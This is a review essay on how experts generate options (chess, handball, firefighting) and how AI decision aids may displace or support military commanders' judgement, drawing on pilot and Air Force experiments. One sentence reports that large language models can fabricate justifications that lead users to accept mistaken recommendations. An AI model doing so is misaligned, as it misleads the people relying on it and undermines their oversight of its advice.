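Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, also looked at the options that come to mind after the first. They studied how handball players, who often have only a moment to decide whether to pass or shoot, come up with options and choose among them. They explained this with a rule of thumb they called "take the first". A player's memory produces the option that best fits the situation, then others that fit less well. The player stops after a few and usually picks the first.

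According to the summary in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022), experienced players stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 per cent of the time. The options also tended to get worse as the list grew. The recognition model depends on this order, which Simon had no theory to predict.

A player's second or third idea will sometimes be better than the first, even if later ideas are worse on average. The decline in quality therefore doesn't prove that experts should stop at one option. Whether a player gains from having more options depends on how well he can tell which is best. A player who judges badly may abandon a good first idea, and each extra option gives him another chance to do so.

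Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, then followed handball players of different skill levels for two years, and the first option again often beat the later ones. *When to blink and when to think* tested 54 players and found that those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better. But the experts were also more intuitive, so the better choices may have come from skill rather than from that preference.

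### What more time adds

Moxley, Ericsson, Charness and Krampe produced the best-known contrary result in 2012. They gave chess players five minutes on each of a set of tactical positions and asked them to think aloud, as Klein's team had done, but they also graded the final choice. The stronger players had an average Elo rating of 2,194 and the weaker ones 1,836. (Elo is the standard scale of chess strength, on which beginners score below 1,000 and grandmasters above 2,500.)

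A computer graded the moves, and in both groups the final moves were better than the first ones mentioned, especially in difficult positions. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports how often the players kept their first idea.

| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

In the difficult positions, the stronger players dropped their first idea about as often as the weaker players did. The stronger players had learned from experience to trust their first idea mainly when the problem was easy.

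These results are compatible with Klein's. His team found that most first moves were playable, and Moxley's team found that further thought could still improve on them. Under the recognition model, an expert's first option has to be good enough, not the best, so Moxley's experiment counts only against the stronger claim that experts gain little by thinking further. In a sharp tactical position, though, one move may win while several others lose, so the player needs to find the best move.

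Players in both experiments may have deliberated before proposing their first move. Discussing Moxley's work in *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) point out that players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with the position before they propose anything. This phase averaged 3.1 minutes in de Groot's sample. If Moxley's players did the same, their "first" moves already reflected some deliberation, and the full gain from deliberating rather than making a snap decision would be larger than the one he measured.

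Medvegy and colleagues dealt with this by giving their 34 players only 15 seconds to write down a move. The players then had 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to choose a final move. Two of the four positions called for tactics and two for long-term strategy. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, graded every move from one (a blunder) to five (the best).

Extra time raised the average grade from 3.05 to 3.36. The two weaker groups improved, but the ten players in the top group, all grandmasters or international masters, did not. The masters' first candidate move was better than their second and third, as take-the-first predicts, whereas the weaker players' candidates came in no particular order of quality. The middle group had an average rating of 2,227, so even the weaker groups included players who would beat almost anyone at an ordinary club.

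This is only weak evidence in favor of expert intuition at the very top. Ten masters and four positions give just 40 pairs of moves to compare, and the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The masters averaged 3.75 out of five, so they had room to improve.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players of lower average strength. The first move was not significantly better than the later ones, and the players kept it as their final choice in only 37 per cent of cases. Raab helped to invent take-the-first, but he and his colleagues report that it seems to become reliable only at higher levels of skill. They also conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their average scores of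 2.32 for moves made under time pressure and 2.93 for moves made without it.

The largest body of evidence on top players comes from real games. Vidulich and Tsang studied 20 grandmasters who had played both slow and "blitz" games in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999. The slow games allowed about three minutes a move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. They compared 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents, which ruled out the possibility that the players had met tougher opposition in one format.

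A chess program found a better move than the grandmaster's in 20 per cent of the positions it graded from slow games and 27 per cent of those from blitz games. The average mistake also grew, from about one pawn's worth of advantage to about one and a half, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz. But even at 7.5 seconds a move, the program found nothing better in nearly three-quarters of the positions, much as the recognition view would predict.

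In an earlier comparison, which Klein co-wrote in 1988, fast play did not seem to hurt chess masters. That study is much weaker than the later one because it involved only three masters and three weaker players, and the expert who graded the moves could not tell the two groups apart even in slow games.

Vidulich and Tsang then examined 11 world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. For most of the game, champions lost less to errors per move when they moved in under a minute than when they took longer. Their fast moves contained fewer errors, although those errors were bigger on average. The champions seem to have known which positions needed no thought. In the last five moves before the deadline, the average loss on fast moves rose sharply and exceeded the loss on slower ones.

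A fast decision is better evidence of skill when the person could have taken longer. In the fireground interviews, the 122 decisions made within a minute include some by officers who had no need to think and some by officers who had no time to, and the count doesn't separate them.

### A good idea that hides a better one

More time helps only if the expert uses it to look for different options. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) describe experiments they published in 2008 on what happens when a familiar idea comes to mind first. Psychologists use *Einstellung*, German for "setting" or "attitude", to mean thinking that past experience has fixed on one approach.

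Researchers showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shorter. One was the "smothered mate", a well-known five-move sequence in which a knight traps a king behind its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who failed to find it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

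| Skill level | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average player) | Not tested | 0% |

The short win was well within the experts' ability. But when the familiar solution was also available, International Masters did only about as well as Class A players did without it, and Candidate Masters did no better than average players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the drop in performance at about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning a game.

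They then tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. The players said, and presumably believed, that they were searching for a shorter win, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those they needed for the shorter win. Even when the smothered mate was no longer possible, players who had first worked on the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to find the short win, against 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen the earlier version.

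A defender of one-at-a-time evaluation can fairly reply that the five-move solution still wins the game. Similarly, a commander who puts out a fire by a slightly slower method has lost little. Every expert in this experiment also dropped the familiar idea once it plainly failed. The researchers chose a position likely to mislead, so their percentages do not show how often experts miss better ideas in ordinary play.

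A first option is dangerous when it seems to work but has a flaw the expert hasn't noticed. The expert then keeps attending to the features that support the option, which are unlikely to reveal the flaw or suggest a replacement. Something like this may have happened at the overpass, where the lieutenant never considered a rope. A machine's suggestion might have a similar effect on a commander who sees it first.

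Planning staffs have reason not to rely on an order to "consider alternatives," because the players in the eye-movement study already thought they were doing that. Asking someone who has not yet heard the first plan would probably help more.

### When comparing is worth the delay

A commander has to decide whether to spend time on alternatives before knowing whether any of them is better. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied this choice in more than 12 million online games. They start from the principle that thinking is worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. They defined the benefit of thinking about a position as

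Δ*U* = *U*(best move after thinking) − *U*(move chosen without thinking)

where *U* is the chance of winning, leaving aside the time on the clock. If thought would not change the move, the benefit is zero. To estimate it, they ran a chess program twice on each position, once with a very shallow search and once with a deep one.

Players took longer over a move when more thought would do more to raise their chance of winning. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more when thinking would add 0.4 to that chance than when it would add nothing. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit somewhat more closely. Players also slowed down when several moves looked about equally promising, even if their first choice turned out to be right. This was sensible, because they could not have known beforehand that it was right.

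The same principle explains why a fire commander and a planning staff can both be right to work differently. The following illustration comes from none of these studies, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an option is either good or poor. The commander's first idea is good with probability *p*, and each further idea is good with probability *q*, independently of the others. Considering *n* options helps only when the first is poor and at least one of the rest is good. If a good option is worth *D* more than a poor one, and the delay costs *L*, comparing pays when

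(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹] × *D* > *L*

Let *p* be 0.6, *q* be 0.5 and *n* be three. The left-hand side is then 0.4 × 0.75 × *D*, or 0.3*D*.

| | Growing fire | Plan due tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a good option over a poor one | 10 rooms saved | 20 casualties avoided |
| Expected gain from comparing three options | 3 rooms | 6 casualties |
| Time the comparison takes | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
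| Cost of the delay | 6 rooms | 1.5 casualties |
| Better course | Act on the first option | Compare |

In the fire, two rooms are alight and the number doubles every minute, so eight are burning after two minutes. In the planning case, the enemy will not move before morning, but each hour the staff spends comparing options leaves the troops an hour less to prepare and adds half a casualty. The chance of finding a better option is the same in both cases. Comparing is worthwhile only in the planning case, because the harm from delay is a quarter of the possible benefit there and twice the possible benefit in the fire.

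Whether comparing options is worthwhile can also change within each case. The fire commander loses less than one room during a 30-second comparison, so it is worth making. The break-even point is about 80 seconds. This fits the few officers in the 1985 study who weighed two actions on a single point in under a minute. If the troops must start moving at midnight and each hour of delay causes three casualties, the staff should issue its first plan.

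A more skilled commander has less reason to spend long comparing options. If the commander's first idea is good nine times out of ten, the expected gain from comparing falls to 0.75 of a room, and comparing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 28 seconds.

The formula overstates the benefit of comparing options in two ways. First, it assumes that the commander always recognises a good option among the three. A commander who chose among them at random would get a good one only 53 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 60 per cent for taking the first. Klein cites experiments in which people using no particular system did better than people trained to compare options formally. Second, the formula assumes that the options succeed or fail independently. If the commander is fixed on the first idea and the other two are variations on it, they will probably share its flaw, and the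 commander will have lost time and gained almost nothing.

### From the chessboard to command

Intuition and deliberation probably both work better in chess than in command. Chess players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a strong player has met thousands of related positions and learned how they turned out. Few commanders have had such good conditions for learning. Deliberation is unusually effective in chess because a player can calculate exactly what follows from a move, whereas a commander who thinks for five more minutes about a hidden enemy may have no new information to work with.

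A commander also has to invent the options and depend on other people to carry them out, while a chess player chooses from about 30 legal moves and can be sure the chosen move will happen. But a chess player must commit to a move before seeing the reply. A fire commander can often send in a crew with a hose and keep considering other options. The time pressure in handball is closer to that of a fire, but mistakes are rarely fatal, and the player who thinks of a pass also makes it.

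The pattern in the results does seem likely to carry over. First options are much better than chance and best in familiar situations, and further thought improves them most when the problem is hard. Vidulich and Tsang point to similar behaviour among surgeons, who operate with music on but stop the conversation when they reach something unexpected. They also cite the airliner that lost power in both engines over New York in 2009. The captain had less than four minutes and had never practised a water landing in a simulator, yet he considered several options before landing in the Hudson River.

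The closest evidence on command concerns experienced British fire officers. Cohen-Hatton and Honey trained them in 2015 to ask what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. In simulated incidents, the trained officers were more likely to form an explicit plan before acting, and they responded to unexpected events as quickly as before. These results don't show whether the plans were better, but they suggest that a commander can briefly check the first option without losing much time.

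## Three views of what a machine's first option does to the commander's own

In 1985, Klein and colleagues interviewed officers including one who had commanded at a chemical plant fire. Foam is the first choice for burning chemicals because it smothers them. But nearby storage tanks might have exploded, and water cools tanks better than foam does. He had his crews cool the tanks with water, then shut it off before applying foam, because the water would have diluted the foam until it stopped working. He judged when to switch by the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks.

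A computer could have given him the same plan, to cool the tanks and then use foam, in half a line, but he would still have had to know what a cool enough tank looks like.

In the recognition-primed model, an action comes to mind together with goals, cues and expectancies. A machine that suggests options may supply only the action. A commander who accepts it may then have no expectation to compare with events, and so may miss a sign that something is wrong. The captain above the basement fire got his men out because the fire didn't behave as he expected.

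Software also arrives at an option differently from a commander. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype intended to suggest plans to leaders of small units. Software agents repeatedly fight the same simulated battle on a digital copy of the ground, and training reinforces whatever earns points. Destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points and losing one's own subtracts 5. Each enemy soldier killed adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.50, so ten enemy deaths offset nine friendly ones, leaving aside the larger awards for whole squads. A plan can emerge because it scored well, without anyone having recognised the situation as a familiar type. Its goals are set by these point values, which the leader on the ground did not choose.

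### The same order, given twice

An invented case shows what a commander could lose. A battalion commander is defending a river that an enemy could bridge in two places, 12 kilometres apart. She has one company in reserve, an hour's drive from the northern site. At five in the morning a drone shows 20 armoured vehicles heading for that site.

Suppose first that she has no decision aid. She takes this for the start of a crossing, which she has seen in many exercises. Her goal is to strike when half the enemy force is across the water. She watches for bridging trucks and for shellfire on her own bank, and expects both within half an hour. The typical action is to send the reserve north. She imagines the drive, remembers a culvert that won't hold her tanks, and changes the route to pass a mill. She gives the order at 5.10. By 5.40 she has seen neither trucks nor shellfire, so she halts the reserve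 at a crossroads and sends the drone south, where it finds the bridging trucks.

Now suppose that at 5.01 a screen shows her an option to send the reserve to the northern site by the mill road. She imagines the drive and finds nothing wrong, since the software's route already avoids the culvert. She gives the order at 5.02. At 5.40 the northern site is still quiet, which pleases her because she sent the company there to keep it quiet. The company reaches the site just after six, as the enemy starts building a bridge in the south.

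She gave the same order both times, eight minutes sooner with the machine, but she understood the quiet afterwards differently.

The commander's position would also differ if she had rejected the action. In the recognition-primed decision model, an expert who rejects her first idea has others to consider next. If the commander rejects the machine's only option, she may have to start reading the situation then, with less time left than if she had never looked at the screen.

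The case is deliberately simplified. A real commander would also see the drone pictures, and an experienced one might recognise a crossing whatever the screen showed. The designers could also have the screen list what she should expect to see by 5.30. A machine's option may lack these expectations, but it remains to be shown how often commanders fail to supply them themselves.

### The commander's own option may never form

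Klein and colleagues predicted that officers under time pressure would ignore aids that suggested options, or perform worse with them, mainly because of the work that the aids of the time required. A machine that supplies a finished plan removes that work, so the prediction now depends more on the missing expectancies.

The prediction was also cautious. The researchers thought the effect might vary with a person's experience and style of thinking. They warned against developing aids *only* along the lines of decision analysis, not against ever showing an option. Their two predicted outcomes also have different consequences. The risk to the commander's own thinking comes from aids that officers like and use, because an aid they ignore cannot displace it. Researchers have since tested the prediction in experiments.

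In a standard laboratory experiment on decisions, people choose among options given to them. The 1985 category for options received from outside stayed empty, but military developers are now building systems that supply them. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the US military's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and presents commanders with options within seconds, leaving every decision to them. The American concept of mosaic warfare, in which commanders recombine many small units for each task, similarly calls for "human command, machine control", in which a person sets the task and software proposes which units should do it.

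In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes two ways such systems can mislead. One is automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In 2003, for example, crews of American Patriot missile batteries had human observations that contradicted the system's automated threat classifications but trusted the classifications, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

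In the "triage trap", the system filters out every target except the one it rates best, and the commander is left only to approve it. Teaching people to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias, but a sceptical commander still cannot choose a target that the system has left out. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. He accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed.

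The recognition model complicates one part of this argument. Experienced commanders usually have only one option in mind even without a machine, so the alternatives are already absent. But the officer who had never considered attacking a house fire from the back could explain why that would have been worse, because his own knowledge had kept the idea from occurring to him. A commander cannot find out why a software filter excluded an option unless its designers have made the reasons available. The loss is therefore greatest when the commander can neither see what the system left out nor work out why.

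Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system monitored hotel cameras for a role-player, who left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's pictures low priority and promoted stronger matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the uneven walk. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. But this system was organising information, not proposing actions. Klein and colleagues preferred aids that show the situation, and the example shows that these can also hide what matters, especially if the enemy has learned what the software ignores.

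### The commander may be able to judge a machine's option

A more hopeful view is that AI can strengthen a commander's intuition. Its supporters agree with recognition researchers that commanders who are short of time will rely on intuition anyway, so it makes sense to improve it. Software could weigh terrain, weather, supplies and enemy strength together and rank the possible plans, so that the staff develops fewer of them. It could also draw diagrams that help the commander picture the ground, or warn a commander who has gone too long without sleep. The commander would still decide, treating the ranking as one more piece of evidence.

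Much of this fits the 1985 prediction, because a diagram of the ground is an aid that shows the situation. The disagreement is about the ranking. The ranking saves time by removing plans from consideration, which is also how Talbert's trap works, so its value depends on which plans it removes. It can be "one more" piece of evidence only if the commander already has some of her own, and on the displacement view she probably won't have any by the time she reads the screen.

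Supporters can reply that a commander can imagine carrying out a machine's option as easily as her own. People do test plans they did not invent, as staff officers do in war games and premortems. One officer in the 1985 study lost command of a fire when a superior arrived and gave him an order he believed was wrong. He had to deliberate whether to obey, so he could evidently find fault with someone else's option. But the officers in that study described mentally testing only actions they had thought of themselves, such as lifting the driver out through the roof of his car.

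Imagining an action also reveals some faults better than others. At the river, it would reveal the weak culvert, because a tank has to cross it, but it would miss that the northern advance was a feint, because the drive north goes well whether or not the advance is a feint. To discover that, the commander has to question the reading of the situation that the option depends on. She could ask a human adviser "why north?", and the answer would show her what the adviser thought the enemy was doing.

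She could ask some machines the same question, but the answer may not be reliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that large language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept mistaken recommendations. A false but fluent explanation might be worse than none, since it could give the commander the wrong expectancies.

Corbett's prototype also has a second mode, in which the leader enters a plan and the software plays it out on the simulated ground. Here the leader's own option comes first, and the software helps to find its faults. The simulation is still crude. It can move one squad along a chosen route but cannot represent the scouts, drones or artillery that a real squad might use. Corbett plans to study how the tool affects leaders' time and mental effort.

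The best support for this view from military users comes from the US Air Force's recent experiments. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in one, told Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on such an output resembles the step in the recognition model where a commander repairs an action before using it. Her comment is one officer's impression, published by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, and it does not show how reliably she and her colleagues could tell which parts needed work.

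### The machine's option may be better

In the third view, a machine may displace the commander's own option, but this may not be a loss. If the machine's plans work more often than the commander's own, a commander who follows them may do better even while understanding less. Formulas matched or beat human judges in most of the studies that Kahneman and Klein discussed.

The main evidence comes from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software developers had about two weeks to build tools for the people who direct air operations.

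| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, 2025: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, 2025: time taken | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3, 2025: plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the tools had to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures in the table and added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. An expert imagining the attack could miss such a mistake unless she happened to think about the sensor.

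Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements could be true if people's plans had about as many faults as the software's, but the article gives no figure for people. It reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of a tool's recommendations that were valid from 70 per cent to more than 90.

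Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds imagining each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Someone, or more likely other software, has to discard most of them first. Producing many options therefore doesn't remove Talbert's worry, because the commander will still see only the ones that remain.

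DASH-3 set a broader task, producing whole courses of action, and its figures favour the machine heavily. But they compare the best tool with typical human performance, and Henley reports no scores for the other tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, described several other limits:

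- The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, for people trained mostly in air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- People and software received the same briefing papers, about 20 pages, but people under pressure forgot or misremembered them.
- The company with the 97 per cent score had prepared the data beforehand, by adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material into a form its software could use.
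- None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experts do at work they know. These people were more like the fire chiefs at the pumping station, who had no prototype for what they faced. The result still matters because commanders do meet unfamiliar problems, and a machine's option is most valuable when their own is likely to be bad. But a commander facing an unfamiliar problem is also less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

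A plan can also be valid and still be the wrong thing to do. The commander's order at the river was workable, with enough fuel and a sound road. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which good models and data are lacking. Software that calculates whether a bomber can reach its target makes the first kind of prediction. A high score on that task is weak evidence that the software can tell a feint from an attack.

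The largest gap in DASH is that its results do not show which plans commanders chose, how often they rejected the faulty ones, or what they would have ordered without seeing the tools' plans. The results cover how quickly the tools made plans, how many they made and whether the plans could work. The Air Force collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH-2, and Henley writes that the evaluation focused on whether the tools led to more effective decisions, but the article gives no figures for this.

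Reports of the 2026 experiments leave the same gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that after a larger trial in May, Ohlund again emphasised faster decisions and a greater "volume of viable options", though analysis of the data was still under way. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the Air Force researcher Elizabeth Frost draws on workload data from the July round to argue that a good human-machine team can free some of an operator's attention, but whether the operator uses it to read the situation is a separate question.

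Richards and Arrington (2026) go further in *The Machine Staff*, arguing that once people have prepared a problem, machines can produce usable options fast enough to justify smaller, more expert headquarters. They acknowledge that the data were prepared and the trial was short, and they warn that removing too many people would leave a headquarters less able to withstand the loss of a key officer or a network link. A smaller staff would also have fewer people who might notice that an option was wrong.

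### What divides the three views

A simple calculation, again with some invented numbers, shows where the views disagree. Suppose a commander orders the machine's option unless she notices a fault in it, and otherwise falls back on her own. Let *m* be the chance that the machine's option is sound, *p* the chance that her own is sound, and *d* the chance that she notices when the machine's is not. The chance that she ends up with a sound order is

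*m* + (1 − *m*) × *d* × *p*

Without the machine, it is simply *p*.

| Situation | Her own option sound | Machine's option sound | Sound order if she notices 20% of the machine's faults | Sound order if she notices 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, invented figures | 90% | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Unfamiliar, with the DASH-3 figures | 48% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

In the unfamiliar case, the machine helps whether or not she is good at noticing its faults, which agrees with the third view. In the familiar case, it makes her worse unless she notices at least a little over half of its faults. She will notice more than that according to the support view, and fewer according to the displacement view. On the displacement view, *p* may also fall, because a commander who went straight to the screen may have no option of her own to use instead.

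The calculation makes the machine look better than it is because it assumes that the commander never rejects a sound option. It also assumes that her own idea is as good as usual when the machine fails, though a clever feint might well deceive both her and the machine.

The disagreement therefore comes down to questions that experiments could answer:

- How often are machines' options sound on the problems that commanders actually face, including those where an enemy is trying to mislead the software?
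- When an option is already on the screen, do experienced commanders still work out what is happening and what they should see next, and does it matter whether they do this before they look?
- Do they notice a fault in a machine's option as often as they would in their own, when the fault lies in the reading of the situation and not in the plan?
- How often does a system leave out an option that the commander would have chosen, and can the commander tell that something is missing?

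## Experiments on aids that propose an action and aids that show the situation

Researchers have mainly used airline pilots to test how a machine's suggestion affects an expert. Like commanders, pilots have long experience and incomplete information, and their mistakes can kill people. In the most fully described experiment, 30 pilots planned routes around thunderstorms with a computer's help. Some had to find a route themselves, some could ask the computer for one, and some saw the computer's route before they had started looking for their own.

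### Thirty pilots and four storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recruited pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Every pilot had a map of the current and forecast weather and could call up winds and turbulence. For any route, the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.

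Ten pilots had to draw their own routes, clicking from one navigation point to the next. Another ten could also set limits, such as no turbulence and no rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also put a suggested route on the map as soon as the case began. All 30 had an aid that showed the situation, and 20 also had one that proposed options. If the 1985 prediction applied to them, those 20 should have ignored the computer's routes or chosen worse routes.

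Each pilot planned the same four flights. For the first and third, the table shows how many pilots took the computer's route, and for the second and fourth, how many passed the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Drew own route | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
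| 2 | Good | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Reasonable, and slightly faster | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own routes stayed further away from it. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one navigation point, where these pilots had to choose the next leg. They zoomed in, saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm, and wondered whether the forecast was right. Most of the others, who didn't have to make this choice, looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

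Both routes were acceptable, so the suggestion did no harm on this flight, but it did make pilots search less. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes worked out more than one, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. The researchers had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain weather, but not that this would matter for this storm. They admitted making the same oversight as the pilots who accepted the computer's route.

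The second flight supports having the machine propose a route, because an aid that shows the situation can't help with information the user never looks at. There were tailwinds to the north of the storm and headwinds to the south, but the southern end looked smaller, which made that way tempting. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map, although it was one click away.

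### When the suggestion was poor

The third flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered along much of the route. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, however, and these two might have merged. A western route was clearly better. Designers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system works in the situations they planned for but fails in others.

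Four of the ten pilots to whom the computer immediately showed the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes. Nine of the ten who were shown the route worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, so most of them had not simply trusted the computer and stopped thinking.

Several pilots compared the eastern and western routes poorly. They drew a western route or had the computer find one, saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without asking whether the gap between the storms would stay open. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would prefer the western route, so he had the knowledge to make the better choice but had not used it.

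Under the recognition-primed model, an expert who rejects one action turns to the next most typical one. Here the computer's route was already on the screen, and the pilots fell back on it without testing it. Telling them to consider an alternative would not have helped, because they did consider one.

Drawing a route did not reliably keep pilots from a poor choice either. The one pilot in that group who chose the eastern route used elimination by aspects, picking one navigation point at a time and avoiding whichever storm was nearest. He never compared the two sides as a whole, and he too said later that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot drew a route east of the entire storm system that used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western one.

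With ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. The wider finding has better support because the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and help to reroute them. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) report on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They conclude that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision. This resolves part of the disagreement among the three views of machine options, since it shows that the influence begins before the expert weighs any action.

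The third flight also gives a very rough idea of how often experts avoid a machine's mistake. Of the ten pilots who saw the poor route immediately, six chose another. The commander in the invented example with a familiar problem had to notice a little over half of the machine's faults to do as well as she would have alone. The pilots were close to that rate, and they had no fixed deadline.

### Showing what is wrong or what to do

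Pilots landing in icy weather have much less time. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft drop its nose, but the two problems call for nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power if the wing has stalled, but pulls back and reduces the flaps if the tail has stalled.

A display can therefore help by showing where the ice is or by showing what to do about it. In human-factors terms, the first is a status display, which shows the situation, and the second is a command display, which proposes a single action.

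Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested both kinds of aid on 27 pilots. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed, and the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate and whether the icing was a familiar kind.

| | Status display | Command display |
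|---|---|---|
| Aid accurate | Better than no aid | Better than no aid |
| Aid inaccurate | Worse than no aid | Worse than no aid, at a particularly high cost |

The second row supports Klein and colleagues' preference for aids that show the situation, but the first row does not support their doubts about aids that propose an action. Pilots given accurate commands did better than pilots with no aid, under the time pressure that was supposed to make such an aid useless or harmful. Status displays also did harm when they were wrong. A display that reports ice on the tail has already interpreted the evidence, and a pilot who believes a wrong report will act on a mistaken view of the situation. Wrong information was particularly harmful when the icing was unfamiliar, which is when a pilot most needs help and is least able to check what the display reports.

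One explanation for the extra harm done by wrong commands is that they make it harder to check the situation. Ordinarily a person works out what is happening and then what to do. Hutchins and colleagues, citing Andre and Wickens, explain that a person who wants to understand the situation from a command display has to reason backwards from the action to a situation that would justify it. A pilot told to pull back would have to infer that the tail had iced up and then look for signs of it, which few people would do in the last minute before landing.

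In 1990 Crocoll and Coury found a similar result in a simulated air-defence task. They gave people an aircraft's identity, a recommendation on whether to engage it, or both. The aid's mistakes harmed performance more when it made a recommendation than when it only supplied the identity.

### A Navy display built on the recognition model

The research programme that the US Navy began after the *Vincennes* disaster produced the most direct military test of an aid that shows the situation. Morrison and colleagues designed a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, to support the feature matching and story-building that these officers already used. They chose not to filter the data or process them heavily, and to leave as many decisions as possible to the officers.

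The designers first asked naval officers what they wanted. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed the officers early versions of the system's windows and grouped the officers by how they would use the system, as "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users". One reluctant user left out both windows that offered a hypothesis about what an aircraft was doing. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the officers wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

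Three parts of the display show how it was meant to work:

- **Track profile.** This drew an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements whenever an officer selected it. On the *Vincennes*, the captain heard that the airliner was descending. A profile of this kind would have shown him a rising line.
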